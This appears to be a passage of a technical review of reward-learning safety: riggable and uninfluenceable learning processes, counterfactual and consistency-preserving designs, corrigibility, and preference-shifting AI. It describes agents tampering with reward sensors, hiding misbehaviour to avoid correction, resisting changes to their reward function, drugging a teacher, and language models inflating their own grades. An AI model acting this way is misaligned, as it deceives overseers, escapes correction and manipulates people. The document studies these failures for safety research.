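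The robot that takes its job from a fair coin would also stay undecided if its default policy were "look at the coin" and its designers put both results of the flip inside a single environment.

### The gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 4 × 3 squares.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | | Money | | |
| Middle row | Father | Agent's start | | Mother |
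| Bottom row | | Stethoscope | | |

The agent moves one square per turn. As before, money is worth 10 under the banker function, and the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor function. Each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward under both. An episode ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and it adopts the first answer it hears. Until then, it gives the two functions equal weight.

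For each of four priors, the experiment compares a standard agent, which uses this learning process directly, with a counterfactual agent, which uses $\rho_\pi$. The default policy moves east three times, so it visits the mother and then hits the wall. Armstrong and colleagues therefore treat the mother's answer as correct and use it to score both agents.

An agent's state consists of its square and its belief, which can be "banker", "doctor" or an even split, so there are 3 × 12 = 36 states. Armstrong and colleagues ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each set-up, with at most ten moves per episode and an exploration rate of 0.1, and averaged the results. The policies that the agents learned have these values:

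| What the agent believes | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, and both careers are equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

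In the first row, the standard agent walks to its mother to ask her a question and back before taking the money, which takes five turns instead of one. Her answer is certain in advance, but it counts only once the agent has heard it. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The detour lowers the score by 0.4 under both reward functions, from 9.9 to 9.5 for a banker and from −0.1 to −0.5 for a doctor. The standard agent therefore sacrifices reward with certainty, and it does so without the relabelling that Theorem 7 uses to produce such a loss.

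In the second row, the standard agent avoids learning. If it asked its father, it would have to become a doctor, and the stethoscope would earn it 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it asks nobody, it stays evenly split and values the money at 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. The correct function gives nothing for money, so the agent's true reward is −0.1. Comparing only the agents' own estimates would favor this agent over the counterfactual one, by 4.9 to 0.9.

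When all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the standard agent asks the wrong parent, the father, because he is nearer and any answer lets it settle on a career. But his answer gives no information about the mother's, so it is no more useful than the meaningless coin flip described earlier. An agent that followed the coin earned an average reward of 2.75, measured by the right career, and a penalty of 0.1 for each of three turns reduces this to 2.45. Taking the money without asking anyone would have earned 4.9 by the mother's standard.

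The counterfactual agent walks to the mother in this case, but it gains little by doing so. Her answer is worth 0.5 to it, and the four extra turns reduce its reward by 0.4. If she were one square further away, asking her would be worth 4.8 and the agent would go directly to the money. Armstrong and colleagues report that Q-learning was slow to find the best policies for this prior, perhaps because the options are close in value.

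In the last row, the two agents behave identically and ask the father, because his answer is certain to match the mother's. The counterfactual agent never has to carry out its default policy, and here asking the father is a quicker way to find out what it would have learned from that policy.

These experiments confirm the arithmetic in a very small world. The designers gave each agent the correct beliefs and specified how every answer would change them, so Q-learning only had to find the best route. The agents did not have to work out what would have happened under another policy, as they would have to in a messier environment.

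### The default policy decides what is correct

In the gridworld, the mother is right because the default policy goes east, not because she is a better judge of careers than the father. If the policy went west, the father would be right and some of the results would be swapped.

In the first row of the table, the counterfactual agent would now take the stethoscope and score 0.9. The standard agent would still visit the mother and take the money, for a true reward of −0.5. In the third row, the standard agent would ask the correct parent, so its true reward would rise from 2.45 to 5.2, the same as the counterfactual agent's.

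The default policy could also walk straight into a wall. The original process would then leave the agent evenly split in all four environments, so the process produced by equation 17 would too. That process would be uninfluenceable, but the agent couldn't learn anything about its career and would take the money every time.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, raise a similar worry about a counterfactual design. The agent can't ask for a particular kind of information and have the answer count. It depends on whether the default policy would have reached a situation that produces that information. They suggest a default policy that seeks knowledge or acts at random. But a policy that asks many questions has more chances to influence the people it asks, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*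 recommends a default that exerts as little influence as possible.

The method also takes more computation. The agent must simulate what people would have told it under the default policy, work out what its reward learner would have inferred from that, and in principle repeat this at every step.

### Correcting the average

Unriggability is an algebraic condition, so designers can also impose it algebraically. In an appendix, Armstrong and colleagues calculate how much each action would shift the average reward function, then add a correction that cancels the shift.

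This repair needs a default policy $\pi$ too. Write $e_\rho(h,\pi,\xi)$ for the average reward function that the original process would produce if the agent followed $\pi$ from the partial history $h$ onwards. Write $e^*(h)$ for the corrected average, which starts at $e_\rho(h_0,\pi,\xi)$. The correction for taking action $a$ after $h_m$ is

$$
T(h_m a)=e^*(h_m)-\sum_o P(o\mid h_m a,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_m a o,\pi,\xi). \tag{18}
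$$

The designers add $T(h_m a)$ to every reward function that the original process could assign after this action. The new average is then $e^*(h_m)$ whichever action the agent takes. They repeat the calculation for each later action in turn. Equation 10 holds at every step, so the corrected process is unriggable.

The child expects to hear "banker" with probability 0.7 from its mother and 0.6 from its father, so its average reward function scores 7.3 if it asks the mother and 6.4 if it asks the father. If asking the mother is the default, the correction for asking the father is $0.1(R_B-R_D)$, which adds 0.9 to the score of every history. If the father says "banker", the child now learns $1.1R_B-0.1R_D$, which scores 10.9. If he says "doctor", it learns $0.1R_B+0.9R_D$, which scores 1.9. The average is 0.6 × 10.9 + 0.4 × 1.9 = 7.3, so the child no longer gains by choosing its mother.

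The coefficients of these mixtures always add up to 1, but some can be negative. In an example from the appendix, one action always leads to the reward function $R$. The other leads to $R$ or $R'$ with equal probability, depending on what the agent observes. If the default policy takes the first action, the correction for the second is $\tfrac12R-\tfrac12R'$:

| What happens | Original reward function | Corrected reward function |
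|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the default action | $R$ | $R$ |
| It takes the other action and observes $o$ | $R$ | $\tfrac32R-\tfrac12R'$ |
| It takes the other action and observes $o'$ | $R'$ | $\tfrac12R+\tfrac12R'$ |

The negative coefficient means that the agent would avoid something that both original functions either rewarded or ignored. As an example of the effect on learning, suppose $R$ is the gridworld's banker function, $R'$ is its doctor function, there is no penalty for each turn, and the second action is asking the mother. If she says "banker", money is worth 15 to the agent and the stethoscope −0.5. If she says "doctor", money is still worth 5 and the stethoscope only 0.5. The agent takes the money after either answer and expects a reward of 10 whether it asks or not. It has no reason to avoid asking her, but it won't become a doctor even if she says "doctor".

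Armstrong and colleagues didn't run this repair in the gridworld, but its results can be worked out. With "go to the mother" as the default, it fixes both riggable cases. Whatever the agent does, it ends up with the banker function in the first row and the doctor function in the second, so it scores 9.9 and 0.9. In the third row the process is already unriggable, so every correction is zero, and the agent still asks its father and earns only 2.45. The counterfactual method solves that case too because it changes whose answer counts.

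### Restricting what the agent may do

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter restricted the agent's actions instead of changing the learning rule. In their model, the agent takes one action, which leads to a state $s$, and then sees a reward $r$. If nobody has tampered with the reward sensor, $r$ is the true utility of $s$. The agent doesn't know the true utility function and tries to infer it from the reward.

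The agent has two ways to predict the reward. $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that it will actually see $r$ in the state $s$, taking any tampering into account. $C(r\mid s)$ comes from its beliefs about values alone, and is the total probability of the utility functions that give $s$ the score $r$. The two should agree when the sensor is honest. The agent may therefore take an action $a$ only if

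$$
B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every reward }r\text{ and every state }s\text{ that }a\text{ might lead to}. \tag{19}
$$

Everitt and Hutter call such actions consistency preserving. Designers can check for this property by comparing two of the agent's predictions, without having to list the ways of tampering with a sensor or inspect the agent's model of the world for signs of tampering.

In the paper's chess example, the agent can end up in a neutral position or lose. Both of its candidate utility functions score the neutral position at 0. For losing, one gives −1 and has probability 2/3, and the other gives 1 and has probability 1/3. An unrestricted agent will lose on purpose and set its sensor to report 1. It then concludes from the report that losing was good all along, so it values the result at 1. Equation 19 forbids this, because the agent is certain to see a reward of 1 while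 its beliefs about values make that reward only one-third likely. The agent may still lose without setting the sensor, but the expected value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter present their restriction as a version of conservation of expected ethics. They prove that a consistency-preserving action leaves the expected probability of each utility function unchanged. The converse also holds in their model, because each utility function predicts exactly one reward in a given state, so its expected probability can stay the same only if $B$ and $C$ agree about that reward. The restriction is stricter than equation 2 because it must hold in every state that the action might lead to, whereas equation 2 averages over those states. In this respect it is closer to equation 3, with the state as the fact $h$.

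The value of a permitted action is therefore the average score of the states it leads to, according to the agent's current beliefs about utility functions. The reported reward does not affect this value, so the agent gains nothing by faking the reward.

The restriction still permits some tampering. The paper says the chess agent could use a sensor that swaps 1 and −1. This isn't quite right for a lost game, since the swap would make a reward of 1 appear two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. The restriction would allow the swap if the two utility functions were equally likely, which is also when reversing people's answers conserves expected ethics.

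Everitt and Hutter tested the design in a toy model with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four sensor settings (honest, reversed, always −3 and always 3). An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose the setting that reported 3. The restricted agent inferred its beliefs about ten utility functions from two states where the sensor was known to be honest, then chose only among consistent actions. Under most settings of the model, the consistent actions were those with an honest sensor. The uneven prior usually excluded the reversed sensor too.

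The theorem covers only one action and one reward. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter use a "corruption test" to extend the idea to longer interactions. The test permits a policy only if the expected future probability of every reward function equals its current probability. They warn that sometimes no policy will pass, for instance when the agent can perfectly predict what its reward learner is about to infer.

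Like the cake agent that foresaw its programmer's answer, the gridworld agent whose parents would both say "doctor" could pass the test only by never asking. It would then take the money and get a true reward of −0.1. Everitt and Hutter suggest comparing a policy with a default policy instead of with the agent's current belief. If the default is to ask the mother, the agent must ask somebody. It would ask its father, who is nearer, and get 0.7. The counterfactual agent does slightly better, getting 0.9, because it doesn't have to hear an answer it can already foresee.

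### Designs against reward tampering

The reward-tampering paper compares several designs in its rocks and diamonds example. The agent starts out mistakenly valuing rocks, and it can either let its user correct this or use the tiles to change its rewards itself.

| Design | How it evaluates plans | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Current function, considering later changes | By its present reward function, foreseeing that a changed function would change its later actions | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
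| Current function, ignoring later changes | By its present reward function, as if it would follow this function for ever | Leaves the tiles alone, doesn't avoid the user and gathers diamonds |
| Direct learning | By the user's intended function, which it infers from what the user says or does | Visits the user and gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual | By the function it would have received under a safe default policy | Predicts that the user would choose diamonds and gathers them |

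The first two designs judge the future by the agent's present reward function, an approach that had already caused problems for Armstrong's lever-operated robot. An agent that foresees a change to this function tries to prevent it, so the rock-gathering agent keeps its mistaken function. An agent that ignores the change has no such motive and acts on whatever function it currently has, which is the right one after the correction.

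Such an agent doesn't need an unriggable learning process, because it never plans around what it will learn. But for the same reason, it can't act on corrections it could foresee. Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report describes an agent that has worked out that people disapprove of stealing, although its reward learner has not yet learned this. If the agent ignores future learning, it will probably steal anyway and stop only when people correct it. It also doesn't protect its reward function from accidents or from tampering by other people.

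Direct learners and counterfactual agents both plan for what they may learn. A direct learner relies on its designers to specify how the user's statements depend on the user's wishes. If the designers get this wrong, the agent may ignore a correct instruction or trust a corrupted one. A counterfactual agent avoids this problem because it can learn from experience how people update the reward function and apply what it learns to the default policy.

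The guarantees depend on assumptions about the world. In designs that store a reward function in the agent, that function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read it, the agent might change the function to convince them that it would cooperate.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests a practical version of judging changes by an agent's current values. Whenever the agent receives a surprising reward, it simulates two courses of training, one with the new experience and one without it. It scores both resulting policies with its current estimate of future reward, and keeps the experience only if including it doesn't lower the score.

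The experiments covered four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each. One gridworld was a version of rocks and diamonds with a switch that raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10. The ordinary learners exploited such flaws in the observed reward, but the modified ones eventually performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. If the agent's estimates are never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, accepting an experience can reduce its true performance by at most $2\epsilon$ compared with leaving it out.

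The method needs initial data free of reward hacking. For the gridworlds, these data came from versions without the exploitable feature. They determine what the agent values at first, much as the default policy does in the counterfactual method. The rule can't distinguish a faulty switch from a user's well-founded change of task. An agent that values rocks would score a diamond-gathering policy as worse and could reject the experience meant to correct it.

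*MONA* (2025) applies the causal diagrams of Everitt and co-authors to a design in which an agent optimises one step at a time, and an overseer's approval stands in for the longer-term consequences. The paper proves that when such an agent acts, it has an incentive to control the state and rewards of that step but not those of later steps, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control all of them. The design therefore removes the motive to steer later learning, though the agent may still want to influence the approval it gets now.

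Tests in realistic settings have lagged behind the theory. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) cites the 2016 paper as one of many theoretical discussions of agents that tamper with their reward, and says that empirical demonstrations remain limited.

### Correcting an agent while it runs

Learning while acting was attractive partly because people could correct the reward function when the agent found an exploit. Armstrong and colleagues concede in their conclusion that allowing such corrections conflicts with their two conditions, because a process that people can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable".

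Suppose a robot currently has the banker function and its owner may replace it with the doctor function. The owner does so half the time after watching the robot work, and never otherwise. If the robot works in view, its average reward function will be $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$. If it hides, it keeps $R_B$, so Equation 7 fails. If the robot can wait for the owner's decision before choosing between money and a stethoscope, hiding is worth 10 and working in view only 5.5. To prevent this, the robot's behaviour must not affect the average result of the owner's corrections, but people usually correct a robot because of something it did.

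The counterfactual method removes the agent's incentive to hide its misbehaviour, but it also makes the agent ignore corrections of that misbehaviour. For example, suppose the agent must maximise the function its envelope would have contained if nobody had turned it on. If a person sees it misbehave and puts a new note in the envelope, the agent will ignore the note, just as it would ignore one it had forged. If the agent had stayed off, there would have been no misbehaviour, so nobody would have written the note. The reward-tampering paper warns more generally that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update that people would not have made under the default policy.

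Designers therefore have to choose the right default policy in advance, along with the right learning process for it to feed into. They must also define their terms. Armstrong and colleagues point out that if the process is "asking a parent", the designers have to specify what counts as asking and what counts as a parent. This is an instance of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how a symbol inside a machine comes to refer to something in the world.

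The reward-tampering paper proposes a compromise that uses two of its designs at different levels. The agent plans for what it may learn through an uninfluenceable process but ignores the possibility that people might change the process itself, so it has no reason to prevent such a change. If the learning starts to go wrong, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function. The arrangement as a whole may still fail equation 7, because the agent's behaviour can affect whether the user steps in. The agent doesn't exploit this because it leaves such interventions out of its plans, but for the same reason it has no motive to keep the user able to intervene.

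*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) changes the agent's goal to make it accept updates. Each action comes in two versions, one that accepts updates and one that rejects them. The reward for both versions is what the action would have been worth under the original goal if the agent had rejected updates, and the accepting version adds a small bonus $\delta$. The agent receives this reward when it selects the action, before carrying it out, and gives no weight to later rewards. Accepting is therefore always better by $\delta$, however much the update would change the original goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the danger that such designs have to remove, which is that an agent has an incentive to modify people's power to override it if that power would prevent it from achieving its goal.

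Armstrong and colleagues hoped that further research might find learning processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify at run time. For the related problem of people whose preferences change, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compared eight possible objectives for an AI system. Each could either fail to prevent undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical.

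## Harms that remain when the learning cannot be influenced

Uninfluenceable learning removes an agent's motive to manipulate people to get a different reward function, but the agent may have other motives for manipulating them. Koen Holtman, who also works on mathematical definitions of safety for AI agents, raised this problem in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*. He thought the 2020 paper's mathematical approach was most likely a dead end.

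### The smiling teacher

In Holtman's example, a person teaches an agent, and the reward function $R_s$ measures how much that person smiles over the whole history. The learning process gives this function a probability of 1 whatever happens:

$$
P(R_s\mid h_n,\rho)=1\quad\text{for every complete history }h_n. \tag{20}
$$

The average reward function is then $R_s$ under every policy, so equation 7 holds and the process is unriggable. It is also uninfluenceable, because a rule $\eta$ that assigns $R_s$ to every environment produces this learning process. The agent still has a strong incentive to inject its teacher with a drug that causes smiling.

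Suppose the agent has ten turns, and $R_s$ counts the turns in which the teacher smiles. If the agent is helpful, the teacher smiles in six of them. If it spends the first turn preparing the drug, the teacher smiles in the other nine. The agent will choose the drug, and its reward function is the same either way. Proposition 6 doesn't rule this out, because it compares policies only by the reward functions that the agent could learn. The only one here is $R_s$, and the drug gives a higher value of it.

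Holtman liked the paper's aim of defining provable safety properties and said he might still want an agent to be uninfluenceable. But he objected that the name implies a stronger property than the one defined, since the teacher's mind still lies on the path between a powerful optimiser and its reward. He speculated that designers need a model that separates the teacher's state of mind, or at least some of its effects, from the rest of the environment. They could then look for designs that give the agent no incentive to control the teacher's state of mind.

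Such a model would let designers describe the problem, but they would still have to decide which effects on the teacher are acceptable. A good meal also makes people smile by changing their state of mind, so an agent with no incentive to affect that state would have no reason to cook well to make them smile.

### Language models that grade themselves

The closest measurements on trained models involve a reward of this kind. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (November 2025) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds. In the control condition, the reward was an external score for the answer. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect its reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the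 grade was the reward. On summaries, the self-grading Llama model soon earned a reward of about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The average grade on summaries exceeded average accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when it wasn't, so the models were overconfident even without an incentive to inflate their grades. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the self-grading gap was only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic too, but still got 75 per cent of the answers right.

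These results show that models can learn to influence a reward signal, but they don't test unriggability. The rule "the reward is the grade" stayed the same throughout, so the models had no other reward function to steer towards. Formally, the rule is as fixed as $R_s$ and would pass both tests. An experiment on unriggability would need several candidate reward functions and a model whose actions could change their probabilities. The self-grading models also didn't have to plan, because training reinforced whatever had scored well. Both models were small, and raising a grade is about the simplest manipulation possible. The paper warns that larger models might not inflate their grades, or might do so more subtly.

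### What the conditions were meant to judge

Armstrong and colleagues had limited their claim in advance. They judge the learning process, not the agent's reward function or behaviour.

Holtman's objection also applies more widely, because designers can rewrite any learning process as one fixed reward function without changing the agent's behaviour. For example, the child who knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor" asks its mother. If the child instead has a single reward function from the start, worth 10 if the parent it asks says "banker" and 1 if that parent says "doctor", it still asks its mother, but the process is now uninfluenceable because there is nothing left to learn. The same replacement works for every riggable process, so any behaviour that is best under a riggable process is also best under some uninfluenceable one. Requiring a process to be uninfluenceable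 is useful only if the designers have good reasons for their choice of candidate reward functions.

In *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong argued that designers must settle how an agent learns before they ask what it learns, because it is already hard to design a process that captures any fact about the outside world, let alone the right one.

He had drawn a similar distinction in 2016, when he divided the problem of learning values into three aims. The agent should want to learn. Its learning should be unbiased, meaning that it doesn't try to steer the result, and Armstrong identified this aim with conservation of expected ethics. Finally, its learning should be safe, meaning that the learning process doesn't lead it to harm the world. He then judged several designs by these aims:

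| Design | Wants to learn | Unbiased | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional value learning | Yes | No | No |
| Indifference to changes in values | No | No | Yes, but its counterfactuals may undermine this |
| "Guarded learning", which he was about to present | Yes | Yes | No |
| A boxed oracle that learns what people would value if it had never existed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The boxed oracle, a machine that can't act on the outside world, shows why safe learning and unbiased learning are separate aims. Its learning is safe because of the box and unbiased because of the counterfactual.

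Unbiased learning can still hurt people if the agent isn't boxed. The evenly split career agent, for example, has no preference about which answer its mother gives, but it would give up some reward to learn what she thinks. If frightening her into an honest answer takes fewer turns than waiting for a convenient moment, the agent will frighten her, unless its candidate reward functions penalise doing so.

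The harm from Holtman's agent comes entirely from what it values. The agent has nothing to learn, so its learning can be neither biased nor unsafe. None of the three aims therefore covers the smiling teacher. Armstrong had noted in 2016 that an indifferent agent's utility function might be unsafe even though its learning process was not.

Given these distinctions, the definitions do not fail at their own task, but Holtman is right in practice, because an agent can satisfy both conditions and still drug its teacher. "Dead end" still seems too strong. The gridworld agent that avoided asking its parents had two sensible reward functions and ignored the correct one, so removing the incentive to rig would have helped. But the 2020 paper begins by warning that an agent might manipulate a human in order to manipulate its own learning, and its conditions protect the human only from manipulation that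 serves that purpose.

### When the agent's prior is wrong

Holtman also worried about agents that satisfy the conditions only because they have false beliefs. If an agent can in fact influence its reward function, a prior that rules this out must include strange assumptions about the world. He thought these assumptions might lead to unsafe behaviour or just to great inefficiency, but he hadn't found a toy example that showed this clearly.

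A household robot might believe that each morning its owner already wants either cooking or washing, with equal probability, and will say which if asked. Under this prior, the robot's learning is uninfluenceable. But if the owner actually has no preference and agrees to whichever job the robot mentions first, a robot that always asks "Cooking or washing?" will hear "cooking" every day. The robot isn't trying to steer the answer, and it has no reason to avoid doing so.

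Suppose the robot now varies the order at random, and for ten days the owner picks the first job it mentions. The robot's prior gives this a 1 in 1,024 chance. But that prior also gives zero probability to every world in which the order matters, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, so the robot will go on treating the answers as evidence about its owner.

The designers could widen the prior to include owners like this one, so that the robot could learn that the order matters. But if the robot still adopted whatever answer it heard, correcting its beliefs in this way would make its learning riggable, because it could choose its own reward function by choosing the order.

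Holtman argued that designers should first look for useful constraints on the actual environment, and build them into the agent's prior only as a backup where the environment lacks them. If an agent looks up what is right on a list, for example, designers would make the list read-only rather than give the agent a prior under which it can't edit the list. It is harder to find an equivalent of the read-only list when the agent learns from a person's answers.

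### Defining "asking" and "parent"

Even a true prior doesn't help if the designers have set the agent to learn the wrong fact. A poor definition of "asking" or "parent" could cause this, and Armstrong and colleagues leave this symbol grounding problem outside their paper's scope. Their model uses single letters for the child's actions and the parents' answers, but in a real house the designers would have to define both in terms of what the agent's sensors detect.

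Suppose the designers use the counterfactual method, with "go to the mother's room and ask" as the default policy. They define the mother's answer as the first career name that the robot's microphone would then pick up. In most environments that name would come from the mother, but in some it would come from a radio. The process is uninfluenceable in either case, because the robot can't change what the microphone would have picked up under the default policy. If the radio is on, however, the robot will work out what the radio would have said and treat that as the mother's answer.

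Even when the mother's answer is well defined, what she says can differ from what she wants. Armstrong compares this to the philosophical gap between "is" and "ought". Observable facts don't establish anyone's preferences without assumptions that connect the two, and the designers have to build those assumptions into the learning process. He thinks that he and moral realists, who believe in moral facts, differ mainly in emphasis. He says that people need to find good assumptions, while realists treat them as obvious. He also suspects that the "true" preferences such a process should track are ill-defined and may not exist.

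### When people's preferences really change

The examples so far mostly treat a person's preferences as fixed, even when the agent has trouble learning them. Micah Carroll and co-authors drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's state of mind, $\theta$, is part of the state of the world, and the agent's actions can change it. Each $\theta$ has a reward function $R_\theta$, which can score any action, including those taken when the person is in a different state of mind. For example, Bob can say now how much he objects to being shown conspiracy theories later, after he has come to believe them.

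There is some evidence that computer systems change people in this way. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what they saw shifted the emotions they expressed. It also cites a randomised study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised.

Suppose the designers let an agent's reward function be whatever the person wants at the end. If the agent can shift those wants on average, equation 7 fails. In this case the riggability doesn't come from a careless definition or a mistaken prior, because the agent's influence on the person is real. To avoid it, the designers need a target that doesn't depend on the agent's policy. Three of the eight objectives that Carroll and co-authors compare have this property:

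| Objective | Preferences used to judge the outcome | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | It ignores later changes of mind, even good ones |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had at each moment if the system had done nothing | It gives up on helping people improve their preferences beyond this |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | The designers must decide which set that is |

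The second objective is essentially the counterfactual method with inaction as the default policy. All three objectives can be uninfluenceable in the 2020 sense, because each depends only on how the person starts out, how the person would have developed without the system, or what the designers decide.

All three targets can also reward a system for changing the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could persuade him to. He would hate being a poet, and his new preferences would give each further step a score of −10. Both his initial preferences and the ones he would have kept if left alone favour the persuasion, so under either target the assistant makes him a poet and keeps him one. The same happens under a privileged target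 if the designers choose Derek's ambition.

"Influence" therefore has different meanings in the two papers. Armstrong and colleagues mean influence over which reward function is used to evaluate the agent. For Carroll and co-authors, a system influences someone if it makes their preferences develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing. Derek's assistant can't affect its target, but it pursues that target by changing Derek.

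Another of the eight objectives forbids this second kind of influence directly. It requires each way the person's preferences could develop to be exactly as likely as it would be if the system did nothing. In most of the paper's examples, the best policy under this rule is to do nothing. The rule could also prevent a tutor or a therapy chatbot from doing its job, since its whole purpose may be to change how someone thinks.

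The mathematics doesn't determine which target designers should choose. The paper illustrates this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone when an AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. With the labels removed, this is the same problem as Bob and the conspiracy theories. Many people would side with Bob as he was before the system influenced him, but with Diana as she is afterwards. A general formula uses only the numbers, so it will treat both people the same way.

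Requiring the target to be independent of the policy is not enough either. Carroll and co-authors prove that any objective that scores whole histories can be rewritten as an ordinary fixed reward function, by adding the full history to the state and giving the entire reward at the end. This works even for the rule that judges everything by a person's final preferences. Like the child's riggable process, that rule becomes formally uninfluenceable once rewritten, but it still rewards converting Bob.

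Policy-independent targets exist in this setting, but none of them is neutral. If each person had one true reward function behind their changing preferences, that function would be a natural target for an uninfluenceable process to try to learn. Carroll and co-authors doubt that such a function exists, or that anyone could find it if it did. To find it, designers would need either a model that corrects for every bias in people's feedback or feedback from people in an ideal state of mind.

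ParetoUD, the most cautious of the eight objectives, avoids choosing between a person's possible selves. A policy qualifies only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among qualifying policies, ParetoUD selects one for which no alternative scores higher under one reward function without scoring lower under another. For both Bob and Diana, only inaction qualifies.

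Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. They also say that inaction always satisfies the rule, which is too strong. Inaction always qualifies, but ParetoUD rules it out if another qualifying policy is better by at least one reward function and no worse by the rest. In one of the 2024 paper's examples, about someone who drinks too little water, ParetoUD recommends persuading them to aim to drink more.

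Kanwal and Tran regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, so they propose to limit it rather than prevent it. In their sketch, a system maximises its estimate of a person's well-being over time, subject to several constraints. One limits how much conflict the system may create between layers of the person's preferences, such as immediate wants and lasting values. Another, called reflective endorsement, limits how dissatisfied the person may be when looking back on what happened.

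However, the person looks back with the preferences they have at the end, which the system may have changed. Once converted, Bob would approve of his conversion. Reflective endorsement alone therefore can't protect him, so the proposal's other constraints have to rule out manipulation.
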